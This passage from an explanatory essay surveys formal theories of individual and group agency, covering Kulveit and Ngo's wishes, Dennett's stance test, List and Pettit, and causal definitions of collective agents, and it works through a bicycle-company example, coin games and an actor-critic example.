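# What a formal theory of agency needs in order to describe the goals of groups as well as individuals

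## What a theory of individual and group agents is asked to do

People describe firms, states and committees as having goals in everyday speech, law and economics. They talk about a single mind the same way, even though one person may want both to finish a report and to go to bed. Firms, committees and divided minds are composite agents, which are made up of other agents called subagents (or members, where they are people). The subagents may want different things. A formal theory of agency is an attempt to define mathematically what it is to have beliefs and goals and to act on them. The best-known such theory applies to one agent at a time.

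Suppose a bicycle maker's board announces that the company wants to start selling electric scooters. The head of sales expects strong demand and is in favour. The head of finance would welcome the profits too, but she doubts the demand and opposes the plan. The head of engineering would oppose it whatever the demand, because he expects scooters to draw staff away from his own projects. The chief executive sides with the head of sales, and the company goes ahead. It is unclear whether the company wanted to sell scooters, since two of its three department heads did not.

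### The standard model of one agent

In the standard model an agent's beliefs are probabilities, which measure how likely the agent takes each possible state of the world to be. Theorists often read them as degrees of confidence, though, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, nothing in the mathematics forces that reading, and objective chances would do as well. The agent's goals take the form of a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents what the agent prefers. An expected utility maximiser chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

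EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the possible states *s*, *p*(*s*) is the probability of a state, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state.

Invented numbers illustrate how the model applies to the department heads. Suppose the heads of sales and finance both value entry at 10 if demand is strong and −10 if it is weak, and staying out at 0. The head of sales puts the probability of strong demand at 0.8, so entry has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and he supports it. The head of finance puts the probability at 0.4, so the expected value is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. These two want the same thing but disagree about the facts. The head of engineering values entry at −5 if demand is strong, since the scooters would then keep his staff for years, and at −2 if it is weak. Entry has a negative expected value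 for him at any probability of strong demand, so his disagreement with the head of sales is about aims.

The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* explains that rational decision makers act as if they maximise expected utility, so they need not carry such numbers in their heads. A representation theorem links the numbers to the behaviour. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version, an agent ranks gambles with known odds. If the ranking obeys a few axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces the ranking exactly.

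The most important axiom for groups is independence, which requires a preference between two options to stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option at the same odds. In symbols, if an agent prefers *A* to *B*, then for any *C* and any probability *q* above zero, it prefers the gamble *qA* + (1 − *q*)*C* to the gamble *qB* + (1 − *q*)*C*. If someone prefers cargo bikes to scooters, she should also prefer "cargo bikes on heads, nothing on tails" to "scooters on heads, nothing on tails". Both gambles have the same result on tails, so that outcome gives her no reason to change her preference. The axiom is hard to dispute for one person but less obvious for a group, whose members may prefer tossing a coin between two favourites to giving either side its favourite outright.

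The theorem doesn't settle what the bicycle company wants, because it derives one utility function from one ranking, and the company has three rankings (four with the chief executive's). It contains no rule for combining them into one. An observer could ignore the departments and fit a utility function to the company's conduct, but a single decision to enter fits many functions, including the sales department's and one that depends only on the company's size. Over a longer run, there may be no function that fits, since a company that decides products by the wishes of sales and budgets by the wishes of finance can easily choose *A* over *B*, *B* over *C* and *C* over *A*. Even a function that fits leaves out much of what happens inside the company. For example, a utility function for the whole company would not show that the head of engineering, having lost the argument, was padding his cost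 estimates in the hope that the project would be dropped.

Economists have often avoided the difficulty by not treating a company as something that could have goals of its own. Gindis (2009) argues that the two dominant economic views of the firm, as a "nexus of contracts" and as a "collection of assets", are similar because in both, economists treat the firm either as a legal fiction, used as convenient shorthand, or as no more than the sum of its parts. Either way, the question about the scooters doesn't arise. But ordinary claims about companies, such as that a company wants its staff to be more loyal than they are, must then mean something else or nothing.

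### What Kulveit and Ngo want from a better theory

Jan Kulveit, who founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague, thinks existing theory lacks an account of the relations between a composite agent and its parts. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction, describes dealings between agents on the same level, such as two people or two countries. In its 2022 founding announcement, the group called this "horizontal game theory" and said it wanted a vertical counterpart to cover dealings between levels. One of its examples is a team at odds with the company it belongs to, where both compete for the loyalty of the same individuals.

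In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a post written as a conversation with the language model Claude, Kulveit lists three things he wants from a theory of individual and group agents. Objects at different levels must be of the same type. The theory must be expressive enough to describe real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where a whole gains agency at the expense of its parts. The objects must also be agents, in the sense that they represent intentionality, such as beliefs and goals.

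Kulveit's example of a formalism that fails the first demand is one in which agents vote and the result is a "contract". Suppose the three department heads vote and agree to build scooters on a fixed budget. The agreement has no beliefs about demand for scooters and cannot vote in a trade association, so the theory cannot be applied again at the next level up. He makes this complaint about social choice theory, the mathematics of voting and of combining preferences, in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). He does not want a theory of agency to treat some level as the "ground truth layer", with individual humans as the only real agents.

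Kulveit also finds other existing tools inadequate. Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant's formalism for dividing the world into an agent and its environment, suit actions better than goals. In models of a market and its traders, the traders and the market influence each other, which Kulveit likes, but in the AXRP interview he says the interactions these models allow are too limited. Even letting traders make deals outside the market changes how it behaves.

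Later in the post, Kulveit also asks for a theory that allows different levels to hold different beliefs and an agent at one level to have goals about another, as when a corporation wants its employees to be more loyal. His "holy grail" is a formalism that could express kindness, for example a whole being kind to its parts.

Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, came to a similar demand by comparing expected utility theory with active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a goal is a belief held so rigidly that the agent changes the world to fit it. He finds expected utility theory awkward even for single agents, because it treats beliefs and goals as wholly separate, although an agent builds both from the same concepts and a change in those concepts changes both. As he understands active inference (incompletely, he admits), its agents cooperate internally and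 act strategically only towards others, which he thinks treats one level as special without justification. He argues that the main obstacle to one goal is often another goal, and that any part of an agent that learns from experience will pick up ways of avoiding such conflicts or winning them. So he wants the theory to model internal conflict and to be scale-free, meaning that it applies unchanged to parts, to wholes, and to wholes made of wholes.

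Ngo also prefers the word "coalitional" to Kulveit's "hierarchical". He points out that a theory with three layers, each doing a different job, would be hierarchical without being scale-free, whereas coalitions typically divide into smaller coalitions, as a political alliance divides into parties and a party into factions. The disagreement is mostly about wording, because Kulveit's first requirement is that the theory be scale-free, and he does not assume that the top of a hierarchy is the most powerful part. His example is a university's Tea Appreciation Society, which is above its members in the hierarchy but has little agency of its own.

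### Six requirements

These wishes overlap, and some are more specific than others. The table sorts them into six requirements, though neither Kulveit nor Ngo groups or labels them this way.

| Requirement | What the theory must do | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Give conditions for a composite to have a goal, identify the goal, and allow the answer that there is none | A reviewer of Kulveit's post; in part Kulveit, with his demand for intentionality |
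| Same-type | Represent composites and their parts by the same kind of mathematical object | Kulveit; Ngo |
| Conflict | Represent opposed aims within a composite, and the strategic behaviour they produce | Ngo; Kulveit, as part of expressiveness |
| Composition | Give a rule that builds a composite from its parts, works again on its own results, and does not depend on the order of grouping | Implied by both, spelled out by neither |
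| Belief | Let parts disagree with each other and with the whole about the facts | Kulveit, for different levels |
| Cross-level | Let a whole have goals about its parts, and the parts about the whole | Kulveit |

The attribution requirement comes first because the others can't be applied without it. Kulveit admits that he has no satisfactory answer to what separates a real composite agent from "a bunch of agents hanging out together". In practice he uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which is whether treating the collective as an agent helps to predict it. The reviewer was not fully convinced by the hierarchical frame but agreed that somebody should work out what makes a composite agent real. A good enough answer might make part of the project unnecessary, because if a system of agents can count as a single agent, then perhaps a theory can treat a human being as one agent and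 ignore the parts.

Composition is the requirement with the least precedent. Anyone who speaks of agents made of agents that are themselves made of agents presupposes a rule for combining agents that can be applied repeatedly. The further condition is that the order of combination should not affect the result. In the bicycle company, if sales and finance first form a commercial division and engineering joins afterwards, the result should be the same company as if finance and engineering had merged first. Real organisations often fail this condition, since whoever merges first may gain an advantage. A theory that aims to describe them would have to include the order explicitly in the structure, rather than let it affect the result as a side effect of the arithmetic. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a recent technical paper, addresses repeated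 combination with a recursive framework in which subagents combine into higher-level agents.

These requirements are harder to meet together than separately. Giving the company a single utility function would satisfy the same-type requirement, because each department head has one too, but it would leave out the conflict behind the padded cost estimates. A list of the three heads with their beliefs and aims would keep the conflict, but a list is not the same type of thing as a head. Ngo's own proposal has this problem too, because when agents bargain over how to make joint decisions, it may not be possible to ascribe beliefs or goals to the procedure they agree on.

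The list does not include kindness. A theory that met the conflict and cross-level requirements might or might not be able to express it, so kindness is a useful test of whether those requirements are strong enough. The list also takes a group's membership as given. One commenter on Kulveit's post thought that a full theory should cover how agents form and dissolve, as mobs and companies often do.

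### The comparison with game theory

Kulveit supports the project by comparing the study of wholes and parts today with the study of conflict and cooperation before von Neumann, Thomas Schelling and others gave them a mathematical form. People already knew a good deal about conflict and cooperation, but the knowledge was scattered through books on military strategy, gambling, board games and ethics. He suspects that most people at the time did not see a subject for mathematics there, though a mathematically minded reader might have noticed the same half-understood patterns in warfare and board games and guessed at a common structure. In the AXRP interview he also cites Claude Shannon's information theory, which made precise a notion that many would have called nebulous.

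The comparison shows what success would look like. It is weaker as evidence that success is possible, because it includes only two vague notions that turned out to have a simple mathematics and leaves out those that did not. Kulveit calls the search for the formalism a bit of a moonshot and notes that inventing game theory took some of the best mathematicians of the last century.

### Doubts about the project

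Some critics reject the picture of the mind that goes with it. Kulveit holds that one can reasonably model a single human mind as a composite. A commenter on his post answered that this is a very poor model, more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. In a related discussion, a commenter who had worked in computational cognitive neuroscience for about two decades explained this view by saying that strategic thought needs many higher brain areas working together, and the brain can do only one piece of it at a time. Different goals therefore direct the whole system one at a time. They do compete in parallel, but through simple learned associations with reward, without planning.

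Others in that discussion pointed to self-deception. People seek status largely at the edge of their own awareness, which looks very much like one goal scheming against another. The reply was that a learned association can have this effect without any plan. For example, someone who has learned that closing a web page brings relief will close it. The commenter conceded that the evidence from neuroscience is all indirect, so whether the parts of a mind plan remains an open question. The question doesn't arise for companies, since the head of engineering certainly plans. If the parts of a mind do not plan, a theory that meets the attribution requirement should not attribute planning to them.

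A second doubt is whether to seek a single formalism. The first commenter argued that economists, political scientists and psychologists use mathematics for parts of the systems they study and combine many tools to understand the whole, and that people who work on AI safety may rely too heavily on formal methods. *a phylogeny of agents*, an essay connected with a research programme at Equilibria Network, argues for using a variety of approaches. An economist can describe a colony of harvester ants as a market in which the strength of a scent trail works like a price. A biologist can describe it as a single organism, and a cognitive scientist as a distributed system for processing information. Each description leads to predictions that the others don't. The essay applies the same point to a firm run entirely by AI systems, which might look perfectly compliant to an economist while causing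 coordination failures that only a specialist in many-agent systems would notice.

Kulveit answered that his problem differs from the usual ones in psychology. He wants to specify how the values of a composite should be allowed to change, and he thinks words are too imprecise for that. For example, a learning system could be instructed to minimise a defined mathematical distance between two probability distributions, or instructed in English to make what it reads less surprising. Under heavy training, the effect of the English instruction depends on whatever the system takes "surprising" to mean, which may drift. This is a decent reason to want exact terms for this problem, but it isn't a reason to give up less formal tools for others. A separate problem is that if three descriptions of an ant colony are all useful, a test based on usefulness may find more than one goal in the colony, while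 meeting the attribution requirement means identifying which goal it has.

A last doubt, raised by another commenter, is that a naive scale-free theory is almost certain to miss things we care about, because much of what agents do depends on the forces that select them. Companies can plan investments ten years ahead if no rival could bankrupt them in that time. Ants mostly cooperate within the colony because selection acts on the colony as a whole. Even selection does not explain how millions of people manage to build a country that starts a space programme. The commenter thought that explaining this requires knowing how minds of a certain intelligence extend their values beyond the cases that shaped them.

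Ngo expects a scale-free theory because he sees so many similarities between people, companies and countries. This is a hunch about where to look, and it doesn't answer the objection. A better reply is that a theory can have the same form at every scale and still need different numbers at each. Game theory treats two shops and two states alike, but it doesn't supply the payoffs for either. The numbers may include how much of an agent something is. As one reader of Kulveit's post put it, humans are fairly agent-like, and mobs, corporations and countries are on the whole less so. If so, the same-type requirement has to allow for degrees of agency, so that the Tea Appreciation Society and its members can be the same kind of object but differ in their capacity to want things.

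## Telling whether a group has a goal

Kulveit's working test for a composite agent comes from Dennett's account of three ways people predict things, which he called stances. Someone who takes the physical stance uses the laws of physics, for example to work out where a dropped phone will land. Someone who takes the design stance relies on what the object is for, so she expects an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing anything about its circuits. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the object as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expects it to do whatever would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. This is the easiest way to predict a good chess program, for example. Dennett held that anything this strategy predicts reliably has beliefs and desires in the full sense.

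In Kulveit's post, Claude applied the test to three collections and Kulveit accepted the results. A random crowd fails, because an observer does better by thinking about the individual people and the physical dynamics of crowds. When shoppers move towards the exits at closing time, it adds nothing to say that the crowd wants to go home. A corporation often passes, because it helps to think of the company as having goals, strategies and beliefs about its market. An ant colony probably passes too, with the goals of surviving, growing and protecting its queen. The essay *a phylogeny of agents* supports this by noting that the colony adapts if someone moves the food and finds another path if someone blocks one, although the ants go on following the same simple rules.

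Those simple rules make the colony a doubtful example of a composite agent. Kulveit is interested in systems where it is useful to think of agents on at least two layers. An ant that follows scent trails, drops chemicals when it carries food and avoids obstacles is easy to predict from the design stance, so the colony may be an agent without being made of agents. By contrast, the people in the bicycle company have plans, and the company may have one of its own.

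The philosopher Lars Moen doubts that the intentional stance works even for companies. He denies that ascribing agency to groups helps to predict and explain their behaviour, because members interact strategically, though he does not dispute that people may be right to hold some groups responsible for what they do. Suppose an observer knows that the bicycle company wants profit and that scooters would be cheap to develop, so she predicts that it will develop them. If the head of engineering overstates the cost enough, the company cancels the project. Once she has seen his estimate, the observer can still predict the cancellation by treating the company as a rational agent, but to predict the estimate she has to think about the head of engineering. Moen's objection is therefore strongest where members have much to gain from misreporting, and weaker where, for example, an outside auditor checks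 the costs.

Other critics accept that talk of group goals is useful but deny that it is literally true. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the philosopher Velasquez's version of this view. On this view, a person has intrinsic intentionality, because beliefs and purposes literally reside in a conscious mind, while a corporation has only "as-if" intentionality. It has this either because its behaviour resembles a person's or because somebody, such as a legislature, has declared that others must treat it as if it had intentions. A mathematical theory could still be useful if this is right, because it could give exact rules for as-if goals. But it would need a reason to say that the company acts as if it wanted profit while the crowd does not act as if it wanted anything.

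### List and Pettit's conditions

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit look for that reason in how a group works. According to Fourie, List holds that an intentional agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It also has a capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both. The bicycle company's representational states might include the demand forecast its board approved, and its motivational states might include a target for scooter sales. Its staff and money give it the capacity to act.

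The account is functional, meaning that it classifies a state by what it does, whatever it is made of. A pattern of brain activity and a line in the board's minutes can both represent strong demand, provided that each guides action in the right way. List holds that agency can exist in biological, social and electronic "hardware". He also regards the agency of firms, courts and states as real because, he argues, social scientists describe them as goal-directed and could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour, reasoning that Moen disputes.

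A crowd of shoppers fails List and Pettit's conditions because it has no forecast or target apart from those of the people in it. A company has what the philosopher French called an internal decision structure. This consists of an organisation chart and rules for making decisions, which together turn individuals' acts and intentions into a corporate decision. The structure also lets the company officially expect strong demand when its head of finance does not, as needed to meet the belief requirement. How the official view should depend on the members' views is a separate problem, about which List and Pettit proved an impossibility theorem.

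The conditions are easy to satisfy. On a generous interpretation, even a thermostat meets them, because its temperature reading counts as a representation, its setting as a motivation and its switch as a means of acting. Pettit (2023) requires more of groups. He distinguishes five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, the acquiescence of the individual members, the authorising of a voice for the group, the construction of that voice, and a capacity for commitment.

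The last three concern a group's dealings with other agents, and Pettit thinks that such dealings are also how we recognise a group agent. His chapter *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* distinguishes two kinds of evidence that a system is an agent: its interaction with the impersonal environment, as when a hungry person finds her way to food, and its interaction with other persons, as when she makes a promise and keeps it. Both can be relevant for a human being, but Pettit argues that in practice only interpersonal evidence, which may be indirect, can establish that a group is an agent. He concludes that the group agents we recognise can all make contracts and commitments, and that they are agents in their own right rather than just fronts for individuals.

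The bicycle company shows why this might be so. Its entry into the scooter market is a single decision that fits many different goals. But suppose the company signs a contract to supply a city with 500 scooters. The contract fixes in advance what would count as failure, and the city can now ask for the scooters, complain if they are late and sue if they never come. If the company changes its production plans in response to a complaint, and keeps doing so after the executive who signed the contract has left, its conduct becomes hard to explain by any one person's wishes.

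Pettit's evidence would exclude too many groups if it were used as a general test. An ant colony makes no contracts, and the best evidence for its agency is impersonal, namely how it responds when food is moved or paths are blocked. Pettit's claim is more plausible for groups of people, because their members can pursue their own aims, which makes their joint effect on the environment hard to interpret.

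It is also unclear how such a group could begin. According to Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013), Pettit holds that individuals become a corporate person by undertaking to reason at the collective level. Townsend finds it hard to see how a collective could take that step unless it were already an agent. The problem is less troubling if each founder separately agrees to follow certain rules and the group begins to reason only when the rules operate. But then there may be no exact moment when the group starts to have goals.

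### The triviality problem

Without a further restriction, every group acts as if it were maximising some utility function, so this condition can't tell us whether a group has a goal. A constant function assigns the same number to every outcome. Every act therefore has the same expected value under it and counts as a best act, so a crowd, a company or even a falling stone maximises that function whatever it does.

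One possible restriction is that the act must be better than every alternative. The reviewer of Kulveit's post, who appears to be Vanessa Kosoy, built a small model on this idea. Kosoy works on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision and learning under uncertainty that the reviewer considers one part of a full account.

In the model an agent picks a decision *d*. The world is in some state *w*, and a known process *G* gives the probability of each outcome *o*, given the decision and the state. An observer may credit the agent with a belief ζ and a utility function *u* if the decision it made is the unique maximum of

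*V*(*d*) = Σ ζ(*w* | *d*) × *G*(*o* | *d*, *w*) × *u*(*o*),

where the sum runs over all states and outcomes. This is the expected utility formula with one addition. The belief ζ(*w* | *d*) may depend on the decision, so the agent may think that the state of the world varies with what it does. If no belief and utility function make the decision uniquely best, the agent showed no intent.

In the model, the observer tests a group by treating its members' decisions as a single joint decision and everyone outside the group as part of the state of the world. She can therefore apply the same test to a person, a department and a company.

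### Two players and two coins

Suppose two players each have a coin and can show heads, show tails or flip it. The outcome is the pair of faces, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose both players flip.

Each player's flip can be uniquely best for that player. This can happen in matching pennies, a standard game in which the first player wants the two faces to match and the second wants them to differ. Suppose the first player believes that the second will anticipate any definite choice and show the opposite face. Showing heads or showing tails is then worth 0 to her. Flipping is worth ½, because it gives her an even chance of a match whatever the second player does. The same reasoning works for the second player.

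Flipping can be uniquely best here only because of the first player's odd belief. If she thought that the other player's choice had nothing to do with her own, the value of flipping would be the average of the values of heads and tails, which can't be higher than both. The belief is false, since the other player flips regardless, but the model does not require beliefs to be true.

We can now treat the pair as a single agent. No other player is left to anticipate its decision, so the joint decision determines the probabilities of the four outcomes. If both players flip, each outcome has probability ¼, and the value of the joint decision is the average of the four utilities. This average can equal the largest utility only if all four are the same, and then every joint decision is equally good. No utility function therefore makes both players flipping uniquely best, so the pair has no collective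 goal even though each player can have one.

If instead the first player shows heads and the second shows tails, the pair passes. If that outcome has utility 1 and the other three have utility 0, the pair's decision is worth 1 and no other joint decision is worth more than ½. The pair fails if only one player flips, because their decision is then worth the average of two utilities. Of the nine possible joint decisions, only the four without a flip pass.

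In general, we can plot each decision as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities it gives to the outcomes. With four outcomes, the points lie in a tetrahedron whose corners are the four certain outcomes. A utility function corresponds to a direction, and the best decision is the one farthest in that direction. When the world has only one possible state, a decision shows intent if no other decision shares its point and that point is exposed, meaning that it lies farther than all others in some direction. The corners of the tetrahedron are exposed, but the centre, where both players flip, and the middle of an edge, where one of them flips, are not.

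### Testing the criterion

Some groups randomise on purpose, and the model handles only some of them well. Suppose a third player tries to guess both faces, and the pair wants to avoid a correct guess. The pair believes that the guesser can foresee any definite choice but not a flip. Showing two definite faces then never works, flipping one coin works half the time, and flipping both works three times out of four. Flipping both is now uniquely best, so the pair has a goal, even though the two players do exactly what they did without an opponent.

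A group can also randomise to be fair, without facing an opponent. Suppose the department heads toss a coin between scooters and cargo bikes so that neither side feels ignored. If the only outcomes are the two products, the toss can never be uniquely best. The same problem makes the independence axiom doubtful for groups. An observer could add detail to the outcomes, so that "scooters after a fair toss" differs from "scooters because sales insisted", and then the toss can be uniquely best. But if she may add any detail she likes, she can also treat a coin face that came from a flip as a different outcome from the same face chosen by a player. She can then credit the two original players with the joint aim of flipping, so the restriction excludes almost nothing.

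The opposite error, attributing a goal to a group that has none, is more serious. Two strangers in different cities each put a coin on a table, one showing heads and the other tails. They count as a group with a goal because their choices maximize the utility function that assigns 1 to what they did and 0 to everything else. A function built the same way gives a crowd of shoppers the goal of standing exactly where they are standing. Requiring a unique best decision rules out the constant function, which makes every decision equally good, but it doesn't rule out these functions.

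The criterion also doesn't determine which goal a group has. Any function that ranks heads-and-tails above the other three outcomes fits the strangers equally well, whatever order it puts the others in. And if a pair agreed to show different faces and succeeded, the criterion wouldn't count that as their goal, because tails-and-heads would have satisfied it too, so their decision was not the only best one. The same problem arises for most ordinary goals, since they can be satisfied in more than one way.

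Whenever a group passes the test, each member also passes it with the group's utility function, because the member's part is the only best choice under that function when the others' decisions are held fixed. An observer who concludes that the company wants scooters could therefore conclude the same about the head of engineering, who opposed the plan but does his share of the work. To distinguish him from a supporter, the observer would need to know more about him than this one decision.

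The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic and thought that a full version would first need a better theory of single agents. Still, the model shows that one precise test can apply to both individuals and groups, and can return "no goal" as an answer. A theorist could improve the test by looking at many decisions in varied circumstances, since a function that only rewards what a system has already done doesn't help predict what it will do next. She could also prefer simple functions, but simplicity alone is not enough. A soap film settles into a shape with very little surface area, which is a simple quantity to minimise, yet the physical stance explains the film well. Another approach is to ask whether the system would have acted differently if its acts had led to different results, which is the idea behind a causal definition of agents.

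### Accounts based on shared intentions

Many philosophers would say that the strangers with their coins lack a shared intention, which no utility function can supply. John Searle argued for this by comparing two cases. In one, people scattered around a park run to the same shelter because it has started to rain. In the other, dancers make the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet. The movements are alike, but only the dancers are doing something together, so the difference must lie in what the people intend.

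Philosophers disagree about what a shared intention is. John Searle thinks each participant has a "we-intention" that cannot be reduced to individual intentions plus beliefs about one another. Michael Bratman explains shared agency through individuals' interlocking plans, without assuming a group mind. Raimo Tuomela contrasts acting in the "we-mode", as a member of a group and for its reasons, with acting in the "I-mode", for private reasons.

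Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, rejects the claim that acting together requires shared intentions, but first explains its appeal. An account of acting together has to exclude people who merely cause something in parallel, such as the many coffee drinkers whose habits strain water supplies where coffee grows. It also has to exclude coincidence, as when two people happen to clear bottles from the same beach on the same day, and to explain what gives separate actions a common direction. A shared intention does all of this, because it specifies what everyone is supposed to do and explains why their actions fit together.

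Salomone-Sehr's counterexample is also a ballet. An authoritarian choreographer designs every step and assigns each dancer a part. One dancer is a narcissist who would happily perform alone if the others didn't show up, and the others also care only about their own parts. The dancers share no intention, and there is no point in ascribing one to the company, because only the choreographer intends to stage the ballet, yet they perform together. Salomone-Sehr concludes that people act together when their activities conform to a plan and the plan helps explain why they conform. Shared intentions can produce this conformity, but so can a central planner, or a process like natural selection that preserves some patterns of activity and eliminates others.

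The example is convincing about acting together, but it doesn't show that a group can have a goal without shared intentions, since by Salomone-Sehr's own account the ballet company has no intention to stage the ballet. For that claim we have to return to List and Pettit. The overview *Group Agency* reports that most scholars require a group agent to have a corresponding group intention, while List and Pettit argue that in certain circumstances a group agent can arise without a joint intention. Stoutland (2008) objects that accounts like Bratman's ascribe the relevant intentions and beliefs to the members, when many groups have intentions and beliefs of their own.

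Behavioural accounts can handle Searle's park example by considering what people would do in other circumstances as well as what they did. If the shelter were locked, the people caught in the rain would scatter to different trees, while the dancers might regroup and finish elsewhere. Behavioural accounts also have an advantage with large organisations. Salomone-Sehr points out that theories of shared intention work well for a few people painting a house but poorly for groups whose members are numerous or reluctant, such as a firm whose employees have little choice but to work there. A theory that must represent conflict within a group can't require the members to agree before the group can have a goal.

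The bicycle company has no goal of selling scooters if a group goal requires every department head to intend the plan, because the head of engineering intends only to keep his job. It can have that goal under List and Pettit's conditions, provided that the approved forecast and sales target actually guide what the company does. But if the forecast and target last only as long as the chief executive favours them, he resembles the choreographer, and the goal is his. If they would still direct the company's work after he left or changed his mind, there is a good case that the company itself wants to sell scooters.

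## A causal test for collective agents

While the chief executive is still there, nobody can observe whether the scooter target would outlast him. Causal models are a mathematical way to answer such hypothetical questions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses them to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would act differently if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

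Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, extended this approach to groups. They ascribe agency to a group when someone can predict what it does by treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed. This is close to Dennett's test, except that the predictions must also hold when someone intervenes on the group or its surroundings. They worry mainly that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a larger agent with goals that none of them has, but the definitions apply equally to companies and countries.

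### Causal games

A causal game consists of variables joined by arrows that run from causes to effects. Some variables are decisions, some are payoffs and the rest are chance events. Each variable has a mechanism, the rule that sets its value given its causes.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chose and a 0.25 probability of ending up on the other. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left, so its best rule is to go right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, its best rule is to go left. The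 mechanism behind the mouse's decision has responded to a change in the mechanism behind the cheese's location.

The effect of a change depends on whether an agent learns of it in time to adapt. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, describe a worker who may be hard-working or lazy and a firm that wants hard workers but can see only whether an applicant has a degree. A job adds 5 to the worker's utility, and a degree subtracts 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy. If the firm hires only graduates, both kinds of worker are better off getting a degree. A new law could then force the firm to hire everyone. If the worker hears of the law before she settles on a rule for whether to get a degree, she skips university, since she will get the job anyway. If the law comes later, she will already have a degree she didn't need. Ordinary causal models don't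 include agents who adapt strategically, so they don't distinguish between these two cases.

The worker's best rule depends on the firm's rule, and the firm's best rule depends on hers. The game is in a Nash equilibrium when no player could do better by changing only its own rule. A game can have several equilibria, in which case a causal game gives several predictions.

### From mechanisms to agents

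Jørgensen and colleagues define a context as a setting of every mechanism in the model except the one under examination. A standard of rationality specifies which rules are acceptable in each context. They mostly use best response, under which a rule is acceptable if no other rule gives a higher expected utility in that context. They call a mechanism an agent with a certain utility function if it adopts an acceptable rule in every context.

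This is more demanding than Kosoy's test of a single decision, but it still counts too many things as agents. A constant function still makes everything an agent, and the two strangers with their coins still pass, because a function that rewards exactly what they did rewards it in every context. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore define a non-trivial agent as one that also behaves differently in at least two contexts. The rock fails this test, and so do the strangers if they would put down the same coins whatever changed around them.

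This condition is still too weak. Consider a shop whose price list automatically copies a rival's. The shop's list changes when the rival's does, and a constant utility function makes any list a best response, so the shop's list satisfies the definition of a non-trivial agent. Kenton and colleagues have a stricter condition that would exclude it. They would cut the connection between the prices and everything they affect, such as sales, and see whether the list still changed in response to the rival's. A manager who wants profit has no reason to adjust prices that affect nothing, but the automatic list would keep copying. With this condition added, the definition of a collective agent would better meet the attribution requirement.

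### When one model can stand in for another

The second ingredient is causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly represents a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), for example, turns a small neural network into a short algorithm by dropping some variables and merging others. The simplification is valid because the network and the algorithm would respond the same way to the same changes.

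To apply this to agents, a modeller first matches each variable in the simple model to one or more variables in the detailed model, without using any detailed variable twice. She then needs two translations. One, written τ, turns detailed outcomes into simple ones. The other, written ω, turns interventions on the detailed mechanisms into interventions on the simple ones. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every intervention *y* that ω covers,

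*P*(τ(*V*) after *y*) = *P*(*V*′ after ω(*y*)),

where *V* stands for the variables of the detailed model and *V*′ for those of the simple one. In other words, intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying the result must give the same probabilities as making the matching intervention on the simple model. The two models must also agree when nobody intervenes, and if there are several equilibria, the two sets of predictions must match. The abstraction is strong if every possible intervention on the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed one.

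A group counts as a collective agent if a valid simple model replaces it with a single variable that responds rationally to some utility function. A detailed model of the bicycle company would contain the three department heads and the chief executive, while a simple one might contain only a single decision and the company's profit. If demand for scooters rises, both models may predict that the company enters the market. But suppose the project now needs more engineers, so the head of engineering pads his cost estimate and the company cancels. The simple model fails to predict the cancellation unless ω translates the staffing change into something that would deter a single profit-seeker, such as a higher cost. A modeller can therefore test Moen's objection that strategic members make groups unpredictable by checking whether the two models agree under each intervention.

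Both models are of the same mathematical kind, which satisfies the same-type requirement. The detailed model also keeps the members' opposed aims, so we can describe the company as one agent without discarding the conflict.

### The actor and the critic

A common design in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from rewards, combines an actor, which chooses actions, with a critic, which predicts how much reward each action would bring. In the version that Jørgensen and colleagues analyse, the actor's objective is to choose the action with the highest predicted reward, whatever reward follows. The critic's objective is to predict the chosen action's reward accurately, whether that reward is high or low. Neither part aims to maximise the actual reward, but the system as a whole seems to.

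Suppose, for example, that the system can take action 0 or 1 and end up in state 0 or 1. Action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action 1 leads there with probability 0.8. The system receives a reward with probability 0.2 in state 0 and 0.9 in state 1. An accurate critic predicts 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41 for action 0 and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the two reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0.

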